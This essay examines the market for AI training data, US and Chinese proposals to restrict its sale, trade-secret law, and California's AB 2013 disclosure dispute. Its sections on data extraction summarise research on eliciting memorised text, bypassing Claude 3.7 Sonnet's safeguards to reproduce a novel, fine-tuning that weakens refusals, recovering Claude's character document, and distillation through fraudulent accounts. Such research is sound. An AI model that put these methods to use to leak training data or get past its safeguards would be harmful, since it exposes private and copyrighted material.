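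There is better evidence that bought tasks can help a Chinese model. Besides its GLM 4.7 result, Mercor reported in September that it had trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model with public parameters, on 1,928 tasks. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. This result calls for the same caution as the GLM 4.7 one because of Mercor's commercial interest. The experiment shows what a Chinese laboratory could gain by buying tasks, but it doesn't show that Alibaba bought these.

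Other reporting suggests that Chinese laboratories depend less on vendors than these stories imply. bayesiansapien (2026), in *Lambert*, summarises a visit by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to several Chinese laboratories, which preferred building their RL data to buying it. tomwong001, in *The data industry is still immature*, says they preferred this because they had found vendors' quality relatively poor. The laboratories' researchers spend a lot of time making environments by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba have their own annotation teams.

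These laboratories may still want to buy ready-made data, because it can save them months of trial and error, especially over grading rules.

### The dispute over Mercor

Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more customers there, including Chinese developers. Osawa cites two people who know of the plan.

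In early December 2026, the founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers, according to a Forbes report relayed by Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He said Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of revenue, half the share that Forbes had reported in August.

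| Reported | Share of Mercor's revenue from Chinese customers | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2026 | about 2% | second quarter of 2026 | Forbes |
| Early December 2026 | less than 1% | not given | Foody |

Both figures could be true. Mercor may have lost Chinese customers since the summer, or Foody may have used a longer period or a narrower definition of a Chinese customer. Rapid growth elsewhere is a less likely explanation. If Chinese customers were still paying $6 million to $7 million a quarter, their share would fall below 1% only if Mercor's total revenue exceeded $600 million a quarter, nearly double its second-quarter revenue.

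The accusation would be most serious if Mercor had sold tasks that OpenAI or Anthropic had bought exclusively. No published account establishes that it did. If Mercor sold standard packages or built new tasks, it probably broke no law unless it reused a customer's secrets. Both Foody and Mercor's accusers have a commercial interest in the dispute. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that Mercor had tried to recruit Micro1's employees in February with signing bonuses and an "extremely aggressive offer".

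Vendors use frontier models to write material and judge attempts, so a package sold to a Chinese laboratory could contain those models' outputs even if it contains no American customer's data. Training on such outputs is a form of distillation, though on a much smaller scale than collecting answers directly from a chatbot.

### The proposal to restrict sales

Dagher wants the US government to stop most of this trade by extending rules it already has. In February 2024, President Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to declare that China's bulk acquisition of Americans' personal data threatened national security. The Justice Department then wrote the Data Security Program, which bars or restricts certain sales. For example, a broker faces civil or criminal penalties for selling a Chinese company the location records or genomes of large numbers of Americans.

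The program doesn't cover most training data. Section 202.249 excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets. A simulated company full of invented emails is therefore outside the rules, however valuable it is. Records about real people, such as users' conversations, might be covered if they contain enough of the personal data that the program lists.

Under Dagher's plan, the president would sign a new order about the supply of AI development services to countries of concern. The Justice Department would then list the restricted types of data, from expert-written reasoning to training environments, and the Chinese developers that vendors could not sell to at all. Vendors would have to find out who owned any other buyer and what it would train. A vendor that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable. The rule would not apply to open-source environments or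 datasets available to the general public.

Of the four kinds of sale, only the resale of an exclusive dataset is usually already unlawful, and the injured laboratory can sue over it. Dagher's plan targets sales that no American laboratory has legal grounds to challenge.

### Would it work?

A dataset is easier to smuggle than a chip, because a customer in a third country could buy 2,000 tasks and send them to Beijing in minutes. Dagher replies that vendors can practically check their customers, since they have only a handful and these are well known. He adds that people who report IEEPA violations can receive 10% to 30% of the penalty, which would tempt some of the tens of thousands of contractors who work for each large vendor to report them.

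The first reply is convincing for direct sales to companies such as Tencent, but less so for sales to an unfamiliar company in Singapore that says it is building its own model. The reward would probably work better on managers than on contractors, because a contractor who writes tasks may not know who will receive them. Enforcement would therefore stop regular supply to the biggest laboratories, including the repeated corrections that make custom work valuable, but it would miss many single copies.

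Foreign vendors are another way around the rule. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from an American advocacy group, notes that Indian companies are especially well placed to meet the demand for specialised data and that many vendors already have workers around the world. The Australian company Appen supplies Chinese developers, according to the headline of The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. A foreign vendor could hire the same American lawyers and doctors. To stop that, the government would have to restrict the experts, and Roko's Basilisk observes that no democracy has had to decide which professional expertise its citizens may sell abroad.

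The plan also leaves a gap for data that already exists, because Dagher tries to avoid free-speech limits by regulating the service of building data to a customer's specification. These limits are the First Amendment and the Berman Amendment, an exception to IEEPA that prevents the president from using the law to restrict the export of "informational materials". Treasury sanctions rules draw a similar line and generally deny the exception to material that doesn't yet exist when the parties make the deal.

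But much of what Chinese laboratories reportedly buy is ready-made. A vendor could finish a package of finance tasks, offer it to every laboratory at the same price, and argue that it was selling existing information rather than a service. If the Justice Department extended the rule to such packages, a court might well find that the department had exceeded the president's power. Congress could pass a new law to cover them, though the First Amendment would still apply.

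The lost income would be small for Mercor. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) gives Mercor's second-quarter gross margin as 33%, so $6 million to $7 million of Chinese revenue would have left a little over $2 million before overheads. The true figure is probably higher, because ready-made packages have better margins than custom work. AfterQuery would lose much more. Roko's Basilisk argues that Chinese sales support part of the vendors' business, but this seems true of only some of them.

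A ban might also raise prices for smaller American laboratories. The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that it would damage American open-source work, because only the two or three richest laboratories can afford their own networks of experts. In a hypothetical case, a package costs $1 million to build and five laboratories pay $250,000 each. If a ban excluded two Chinese buyers, the other three would each have to pay at least $333,000 for the vendor to recover its costs. The increase would be much smaller if Chinese buyers were a small share of the market.

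Representative Michael McCaul has suggested a narrower restriction. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies with US government contracts should not also help a "Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" build better AI. Such a rule would avoid most of the difficulty over informational materials, because the government can choose its suppliers. It would have little effect on a vendor that earns more in China than from the US government, and Surge's contracts with the US Army and Air Force were reportedly small. A critical account from the Chinese news site 观察者网, *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), describes McCaul's demand as an attempt to extend American restrictions from hardware to data and talent.

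### Whether Chinese vendors could take over

A ban would also remove American competition from a Chinese industry that is already attracting investment. UniPat is one of several new vendors there. 硅星人 reports prices of about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) for a complete record of someone carrying out a complex piece of work, which is within the range that American laboratories pay for a task.

Quality is a bigger problem for these vendors. Z Finance describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several subcontractors until the people doing the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of the data was carefully made and the rest was padding. Chinese laboratories now test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. This should improve the industry over time, but good quality control takes years of practice, and the American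 vendors started earlier.

Dagher argues that raising China's costs is worthwhile even if some data still gets through, just as chip controls are worthwhile despite smuggling. The case for chip controls is stronger, however, because building a chip industry takes far longer than hiring experts and writing software. A ban on data sales would probably slow Chinese laboratories most in its first year or two. It would also probably slow them more in specialist office work than in programming, where they can use public code instead. Laboratories that already build most of their own environments would lose the least.

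### Restrictions that China is considering

China may also limit the trade. Dagher writes that China's commerce ministry has reportedly begun consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about restricting the transfer of key training data abroad. The claim probably comes from a Financial Times article of July 21, 2026. A Hoover Institution reading list (2026) gives its headline as "Beijing consults companies on ways to stop west acquiring its advanced technologies". No rule seems to have followed by early December.

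The consultation seems to cover more than data. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a large AI conference in China, mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models.

Dagher and Roko's Basilisk both treat the consultation as a sign that training data has strategic value. The evidence is weak, because a government might also prepare such rules to have something to bargain with. Restrictions on data leaving China could still make American vendors less useful to Chinese laboratories. If the rules covered the specifications and error reports that go with a custom order, a laboratory could buy a finished package but would have trouble getting an American vendor to adapt it.

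## Recovering training data from a finished model

A rival that can't steal or buy a dataset may still get some of its value from the model trained on it. Models can reproduce some of their training records, and their vocabularies and parameters reveal a little about the rest. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, which makes much of the original data unnecessary.

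### Why a model keeps some records

Training on a passage adjusts a model's parameters to make that passage more probable. If the passage is repeated often enough, the model may become able to reproduce it. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to produce the passage. Extraction can fail even if the model has memorised the text, so nobody knows exactly how much a model retains. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

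Short matches between a model's output and a text are weak evidence of memorization, because a fluent model often produces the same few words by chance. Cooper (2026) puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words, in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Suppose a model that has never seen a book has a 50% chance of guessing each next word. It would produce a given run of five words about 3% of the time, but a run of 37 words less than once in 100 billion attempts.

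Repetition makes memorisation much more likely, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models the start of a training document and checked whether they continued with the exact next 50 tokens. Comma, a model trained on the openly licensed Common Pile, did so in 0.9% of attempts when the sequence occurred once in its data and 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times. The 48.5% is a rough figure because only 26 prompts fell into that group. For Olmo 3, the rate rose from 0.2% to 2.8%, with 211 prompts in the most repeated group.

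Unusual records also affect a model more during training. A model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from general patterns in language, so it learns little from that particular sentence. If it gives each token of a ten-token phrase a probability of 0.8, the total loss is only 2.2. It can't predict a ten-digit telephone number from other text. If each digit is a token with a probability of 0.1, the total loss is 23, and the model can lower it only by learning that number. A single exposure is usually not enough, but a few repetitions may be.

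Developers remove duplicates from web text but deliberately repeat their best data. If a model trains on a set of expert demonstrations 16 times, each demonstration should therefore be easier to recover than most records in the pretraining corpus. No laboratory seems to have published a measurement of this for its own private data.

### What open and closed models reproduce

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated many samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 that looked most likely to be memorised. About 600 of these came from the training data, and some contained people's contact details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that an odd instruction could make ChatGPT stop acting as an assistant and output training text. They recovered more than 10,000 passages this way for about $200.

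Later attacks work on newer open models. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) noticed that Llama 2 became very uncertain about its next token shortly before it emitted memorised text, and designed inputs to cause that uncertainty. With these inputs, up to 22.2% of responses from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 contained memorised text. The assistant version of Llama 3 was harder to attack, but the rate reached 18.8% after they fine-tuned it in a way that weakened its usual behaviour, compared with 2.8% for an earlier fine-tuning method.

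Ko and colleagues needed no training data to elicit these outputs, but they could recognise memorised text only by searching public corpora. A secret record could have appeared among the outputs unnoticed. Thieves generally face this problem because they have no list of the owner's records to check the outputs against.

Closed models have further safeguards, including refusals and filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe testing four such models in 2025 on books that another model was known to have memorised. In most experiments they recovered 10% of a book or less. In the most successful, they bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% of the same book and then refused to continue. All four models are now well behind the frontier,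 so these results don't show how often safeguards fail today.

Ordinary training can also make memorised text easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer obscure factual questions that contained no personal information. After this training, the share of 200 email addresses from the published Enron archive that the model could recall rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. The test excluded addresses that could be guessed from the person's name. In the same experiment on Qwen3-8B, the model never produced any of the invented control addresses, so its increase came from memory rather than guessing. A developer might miss this change, because general ability and refusal rates stayed about the same.

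### Fine-tuning and the recall of books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. When given summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced some of the original wording, including verbatim stretches of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led them to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories had much less effect, which suggests that real prose reactivated something the models had learned in pretraining.

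The team reported that the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of a book. Cooper accepts that the long runs of matching text are real but argues that this figure is unsound. For each passage of 300 to 500 words, the team generated 100 versions and counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. A good writer who knew the plot would produce many such runs by chance. The summaries also supplied the model with names, events and some of the original phrases. The team removed five-word runs that appeared in the summary, but a model could still build a matching sentence from words scattered through it.

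A breakdown by run length in Liu and colleagues' paper supports much of this criticism. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average, but more than three quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 words or more, which amounts to roughly 3% of the average book. Some results were much higher, however. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

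The team also measured how much of a book the models matched while writing about an unrelated book. The average was 11.1%, well below the main results. But a summary of another book can't supply the right names and events, so this check doesn't show whether the prompts helped. Cooper wants the whole procedure repeated on books published after the models' training, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

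The developer of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, published versions from before and after post-training. The earlier version produced up to 2,680 consecutive words from a book. Post-training suppressed most of this recall, but fine-tuning on Murakami's work restored much of it. This finding matters more to the owner of a secret dataset, because it suggests that a model that does not repeat its training data may still contain it.

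The method would be of little use to someone trying to steal an unknown dataset. The researchers needed a copy of each book to write the summaries and find the matching fragments. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or some $140 a book. The books were also famous, and the models reproduced more of the popular ones. A model is much less likely to reproduce a confidential document that appeared once in its corpus.

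A model could still reveal a company's secrets. Tishler (2026), in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, a lawyer's commentary written before Cooper's critique, describes a company that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own files and accidentally extracts another firm's confidential text. Tishler also warns companies not to rely on a vendor's assurance that models don't store data as evidence that they took reasonable measures to protect a secret. That warning holds even if the models retained far less of each book than the headline figure suggests.

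### Extracting post-training data

The experiments by Barbero and colleagues in October 2025 targeted the demonstrations and RL questions that developers pay for, which are closer to what a rival would want. An assistant is trained on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show who is speaking, and developers usually introduce this format only in post-training. Barbero and colleagues therefore hypothesized that a model given only the opening of the format, with no question after it, would continue with something like its post-training data.

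The team generated one million samples from OLMo 2 13B in this way and compared them with the model's published SFT set of 939,000 records. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The similarity score is the dot product of two texts' lists, which is 1 for identical texts. After reading samples at different levels of similarity, the team counted a record as memorised if the score was at least 0.95.

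The team compared texts by meaning because character matching misses close copies. In one case, the model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same calculation and correct answer as a training record and nearly the same explanation, but different wrong answers. The two texts scored 0.986 for meaning but only 0.699 for matching characters, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Almost none of 100,000 samples counted as memorised when judged by characters. The team estimates that character matching misses at least nine tenths of what can be extracted.

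That estimate depends on the purpose of the count. A problem whose wrong answers have changed is just as useful for training a model, so it makes sense to count it as recovered for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that the model memorised a particular record, because two people can independently write very similar arithmetic problems. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that any claim of extraction needs a comparison with similar text that the model never saw.

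In the samples, the model reproduced some records closely and others hardly at all. It was more likely to reproduce a record if earlier training stages contained similar material or if the SFT set had several versions of the same problem. One-off records, which may be the most expensive to have an expert write, were therefore probably the least exposed.

To test whether the extracted material was useful, the team then cleaned it with Gemini 2.5 and trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 samples. The table compares the resulting model with one they trained on the original SFT data.

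| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.738 | 0.785 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.662 | 0.503 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 0.612 | 0.605 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 0.253 | 0.249 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.511 | 0.553 |
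| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.595 | 0.592 |

The averages are 0.509 for the original data and 0.497 for the extracted data, which has fewer tokens (about 850 million against 1.3 billion). The large loss was in following instructions, and the team suspects that the samples included too few examples of this. A rival could probably fix the problem by adding such examples from elsewhere.

These scores show that the samples make a good training set, but not that memorisation is the reason. A capable model can invent useful questions and answer them well, so a set with no memorised records might have scored nearly as high. Gemini 2.5, which cleaned the samples, was also a much stronger model than OLMo 2, so its cleaning may have helped raise the scores.

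The RL findings are more surprising, since RL rewards correct answers and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions. The team took 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by RL on public problems, and found that it sometimes reproduced a training question word for word, followed by its own reasoning and the right answer. RL had made the model more likely to generate many of the questions, in some cases by a factor of a million. The team also trained a model on 57,000 RL problems, extracted a new set of the same size from it, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on that set. The second model did about as well as the first on four mathematics tests.

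A thief would benefit less than these results suggest. The method requires control over the conversation format, which users of closed models normally don't have. Barbero and colleagues note that someone might be able to imitate the format's markers, but they tested only open models. Anyone who has an open model can already use it or train it further, so extraction is mainly useful to a developer that wants to transfer the model's skills to a different base model. The method recovers problems with checkable answers well, but it would not recover the files and software of a simulated office.

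### The character document recovered from Claude

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, in November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got it to produce a text of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Weiss at first suspected the model had invented it. But ten repetitions gave the same text, apart from one missing parenthesis, according to an account quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025).

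Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful". Without that confirmation, outsiders would have had only the consistency between extractions as evidence. Consistency is a useful sign because a model that invents a long document usually invents a different one each time, but it can't prove where the text came from.

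It is also unclear whether Weiss recovered the whole document. Weiss tried 20 parallel continuations after the apparent end and found no agreement among them, which suggests there was nothing more to recover. Anthropic published the full document in January 2026, and *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives its length as more than 35,000 tokens. Anthropic had kept revising the text in the meantime, so the difference in length doesn't show how much Weiss missed.

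At about 4 bytes per token, the recovered text is only 56 kilobytes, and it resembles the guidelines that laboratories give to raters. A laboratory that trains a model directly on such guidelines should assume that users may eventually recover them. Guidelines that only the raters see are safer from this kind of extraction, because the model is trained on the raters' choices and not on the wording.

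### What vocabularies and parameters reveal

A rival may also be able to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in a secret corpus. Before training a model, developers build a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Most tokenizers start with single bytes, join the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and repeat this many thousands of times. Developers often publish the resulting list of joined pairs so that customers can count tokens. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Liu and colleagues observed that the order of this list contains information about the sample.

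Suppose one pair of characters occurs 30 times per thousand in English and 5 times in computer code, while another pair occurs 10 times in English and 25 times in code. If *a* is the share of code and the tokenizer joined the second pair first, then

$$10(1-a) + 25a \ge 30(1-a) + 5a$$

so *a* must be at least 0.5. Each later step adds similar conditions, some of which set an upper limit. The method looks for the proportions that violate these conditions least. When the team tested it on tokenizers they had trained on five known types of source, the typical error was a little over one percentage point. It was far smaller for mixtures of languages.

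*Data Mixture Inference: What Do BPE Tokenizers Reveal about their Training Data?* (2024) used the order of a tokenizer's rules for joining text fragments to infer what text it was trained on. It inferred that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the text behind the Claude tokenizer then available was code. These proportions may not match the models' own training data, because developers can train a tokenizer on a different mix and also reuse old ones. Llama 3 took its first 100,000 joining rules from GPT-3.5's tokenizer. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) notes that the method gives only coarse proportions. Each source's share of the data, which is worth more to a rival, remains hidden.

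The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes another approach, which estimates the proportions of the original training mix from the text a model generates. The method combines the mix of topics in that text with a formula for how the training mix affects performance, then solves for the proportions. The estimate is only as reliable as the formula, and post-training can skew it by changing what the model tends to write about.

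If a company publishes a model's parameters both before and after fine-tuning, the difference between them also contains information. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public text for documents that would move the first model towards the second. If *u(x)* is the change that training on document *x* would make to the original parameters θ₀, and θ₁ stands for the fine-tuned ones, they look for a set of documents with a high total of

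$$\sum_x u(x) \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 1). A document that would change them by (2, 1) scores 7, and one that would change them by (−1, 2) scores −1, so the method would choose the first.

A model trained on 1,000 documents chosen this way sorted news stories into four categories with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. The chosen documents were hardly more similar to the real ones than random documents were, so the method finds a working substitute for the secret text but doesn't recover it. The team used small models and short texts. The method can't be used against a laboratory that keeps its parameters private.

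### Distillation as a substitute for theft

Distillation is much more practical than any of these methods, because it works on closed models and the rival doesn't have to recover a single training record. In its original form, a student model learns from all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to the possible next tokens. The loss for one position is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_v P_T(v)\,\log P_S(v)$$

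where the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *P* with the subscript T or S is the teacher's or the student's probability. If the teacher gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3, a student that gives each 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's.

A closed model normally returns only the words it chose, so a student model needs many examples to learn how likely the teacher is to answer "yes" rather than "no". The rival writes prompts for the skills it wants, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and uses the rest as demonstrations for SFT. It can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, which produces fresh preference data that stolen rankings can't supply. Barbero and colleagues add that some of the teacher's answers will repeat its training data, so the student is partly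 trained on the original dataset.

In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed accusations. It said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't offer in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, politically sensitive questions |
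| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, use of software tools, programming |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by agents, use of tools |

The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This gave MiniMax access to outputs from the new model, which a dataset stolen earlier would not have included.

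The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company has an interest both as a competitor and as a supporter of tighter export controls. They also don't show how many of the answers were used in training or how much they helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small part of a modern post-training set. But MiniMax's 13 million is about 14 times the number of records in OLMo 2's SFT data, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for collecting that many through false accounts.

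Collecting answers from a model costs little compared with human work. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers at $15 per million tokens would cost $240,000. At the prices that Barber and Denain report, the same money would buy between 120 and 1,200 practice tasks. Long agent sessions would cost more than this estimate.

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold those responsible to account. The memo didn't make distillation a crime or change the legal test for a trade secret.

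Answers from a model leave out much of what a stolen dataset would contain, including the pretraining corpus, the proportions of its sources and the experiments that failed. They show how an agent completed a task, but a rival still has to build its own training environments. Laboratories usually hide a model's full reasoning and show a summary, so the rival may see a correct answer without the steps that led to it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. An explanation written afterwards may be useful for training, but it may not match how the model reached the answer.

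The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, and the rival can't correct them without experts or tests of its own. Like AI-written tasks, distillation is most useful to a laboratory well behind the frontier.

### Is distillation misappropriation?

No court seems to have decided whether distilling a commercial model misappropriates a trade secret. The model's owner would first have to identify the secret. The owner sells the model's answers to customers, who don't have to keep them confidential, and a general ability such as good programming is hard to describe as a piece of information. The training data may well be secret, but a rival that distils the model never receives it. The owner would have a better claim if the answers included recognisable private records or reasoning that the owner had deliberately hidden.

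The owner must also show improper means. The rival would argue that it bought access to a product and studied its behavior, which is reverse engineering and lawful under the DTSA. The owner would reply that the statute lists misrepresentation among improper means, and that opening thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresentation. The owner's argument seems strong against the conduct that Anthropic describes, but much weaker against a company that used its real name and ignored the rule against training on the answers.

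In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A laboratory could make the same argument about taking 13 million answers. But the scraper in *Compulife* was copying part of an existing database, while Claude generates each answer in response to a prompt, so there is no stored collection of answers to copy.

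A claim for breach of contract is simpler, because the terms of the large American laboratories forbid customers from using answers to build competing models. The laboratory still has to identify the customer behind a false account, prove its own loss and collect the money, possibly in China. It may also face the argument that a contract can't create something like copyright in material the laboratory doesn't own. A federal court in California accepted a version of that argument in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which concerned the collection of public posts from a social network. Copyright law offers little protection for machine-written answers.

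Opponents of stricter rules also point out that the laboratories trained their own models on other people's work without asking, and that they defend this as fair use. This makes it harder for the laboratories to argue that learning from someone else's published output is wrong in itself, though it doesn't excuse using false accounts.

The contract matters more directly under European law, because a valid contract can take away the right to study a product. Breaching a valid term that forbids distillation could therefore count as unlawful acquisition, if the owner can identify a secret that the rival acquired.

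Extracting records from an open model is different because the developer has given everyone the parameters. Someone who recovers demonstrations from a lawful download has probably only reverse-engineered it, unless the licence forbids this. The developer may also have trouble showing that the records are still secret. If a standard method can recover them in a few days, a court could find that others can readily ascertain them by proper means.

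## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Laws and courts can also require a developer to reveal facts about its training data. California and the European Union make developers publish summaries, and a company facing a copyright suit may have to let the other side's experts inspect the data itself. A rival would learn very little from the summaries that leading laboratories have published so far. An inspection in a lawsuit reveals much more, but only to a few people under strict rules.

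### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released in 2022 or later that Californians can use, free or paid. Under Civil Code section 3111, the developer must post documentation on its own website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets.

The summary must cover twelve points. The developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and state roughly how many data points there are and what types they are. It must say whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also describe any cleaning or processing and the reason for it, give the collection period and the dates it first used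 the datasets, and disclose any use of synthetic data.

For a dataset with labels, the "types of data points" are the types of labels. A developer with preference rankings might therefore have to disclose that its raters scored answers for qualities such as honesty and tone. Of the items that developers must disclose, this one comes closest to revealing a laboratory's instructions for raters.

California's AB 2013 exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but it has no provision protecting trade secrets and doesn't define the "high-level" summary of training datasets it requires, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, an earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset, but legislators relaxed this because a developer's choice of datasets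 might itself be proprietary.

AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, and that its Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

### What the California summaries reveal

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. Anthropic's summary is longer. Johnston quotes much of it in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* and argues that it falls short of what the statute requires. The table compares some of the two companies' answers.

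| Required item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Public internet, third-party suppliers, labelling services, users who opted in |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
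| Material under copyright | May include it | May include it |
| Period of collection | Since about 2018, continuing | Varies by model, continuing for some sources |
| Date of first use | 2021 | None that Johnston could find |

A competitor would learn almost nothing from either column. "Trillions of tokens" describes both OLMo 2's 3.9 trillion and the 30 trillion used to train Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. "Billions" is even less informative, and Johnston points out that Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. OpenAI's date of 2021 presumably applies only to systems that the law covers, because GPT-3 came out earlier, in 2020.

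Anthropic's summary refers readers to each model's system card for the period in which the company collected public data, but Johnston did not find the period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The summary does not mention the books that Anthropic bought and scanned. According to Popular AI, xAI's California summary also names only broad groups of sources. Many other developers seem to have been waiting to see what the largest companies would publish, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), so they may well follow these examples.

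### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports.

One of xAI's claims is that California's AB 2013 takes its property. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be such property. But Monsanto won only for pesticide data submitted while federal law guaranteed its confidentiality, and lost for data submitted after the law changed, because by then it knew the terms. California could make a similar argument about systems released after AB 2013 passed, although xAI, unlike Monsanto, never asked the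 government for a licence to sell its product.

In a passage of its complaint quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, xAI argued that the information is valuable because if OpenAI discovered that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too. xAI also said that only people who need the datasets for an approved purpose know where the company stores them, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

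xAI also claims that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The result depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California wants the much easier test that courts apply to factual statements about products, such as warnings on labels. A third claim is that the law is too vague for a developer to know how much it must publish.

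Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) dates his order to March 4, 2026, and the law firm Jones Walker to March 5. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which requires a substantial public interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the rule. He concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

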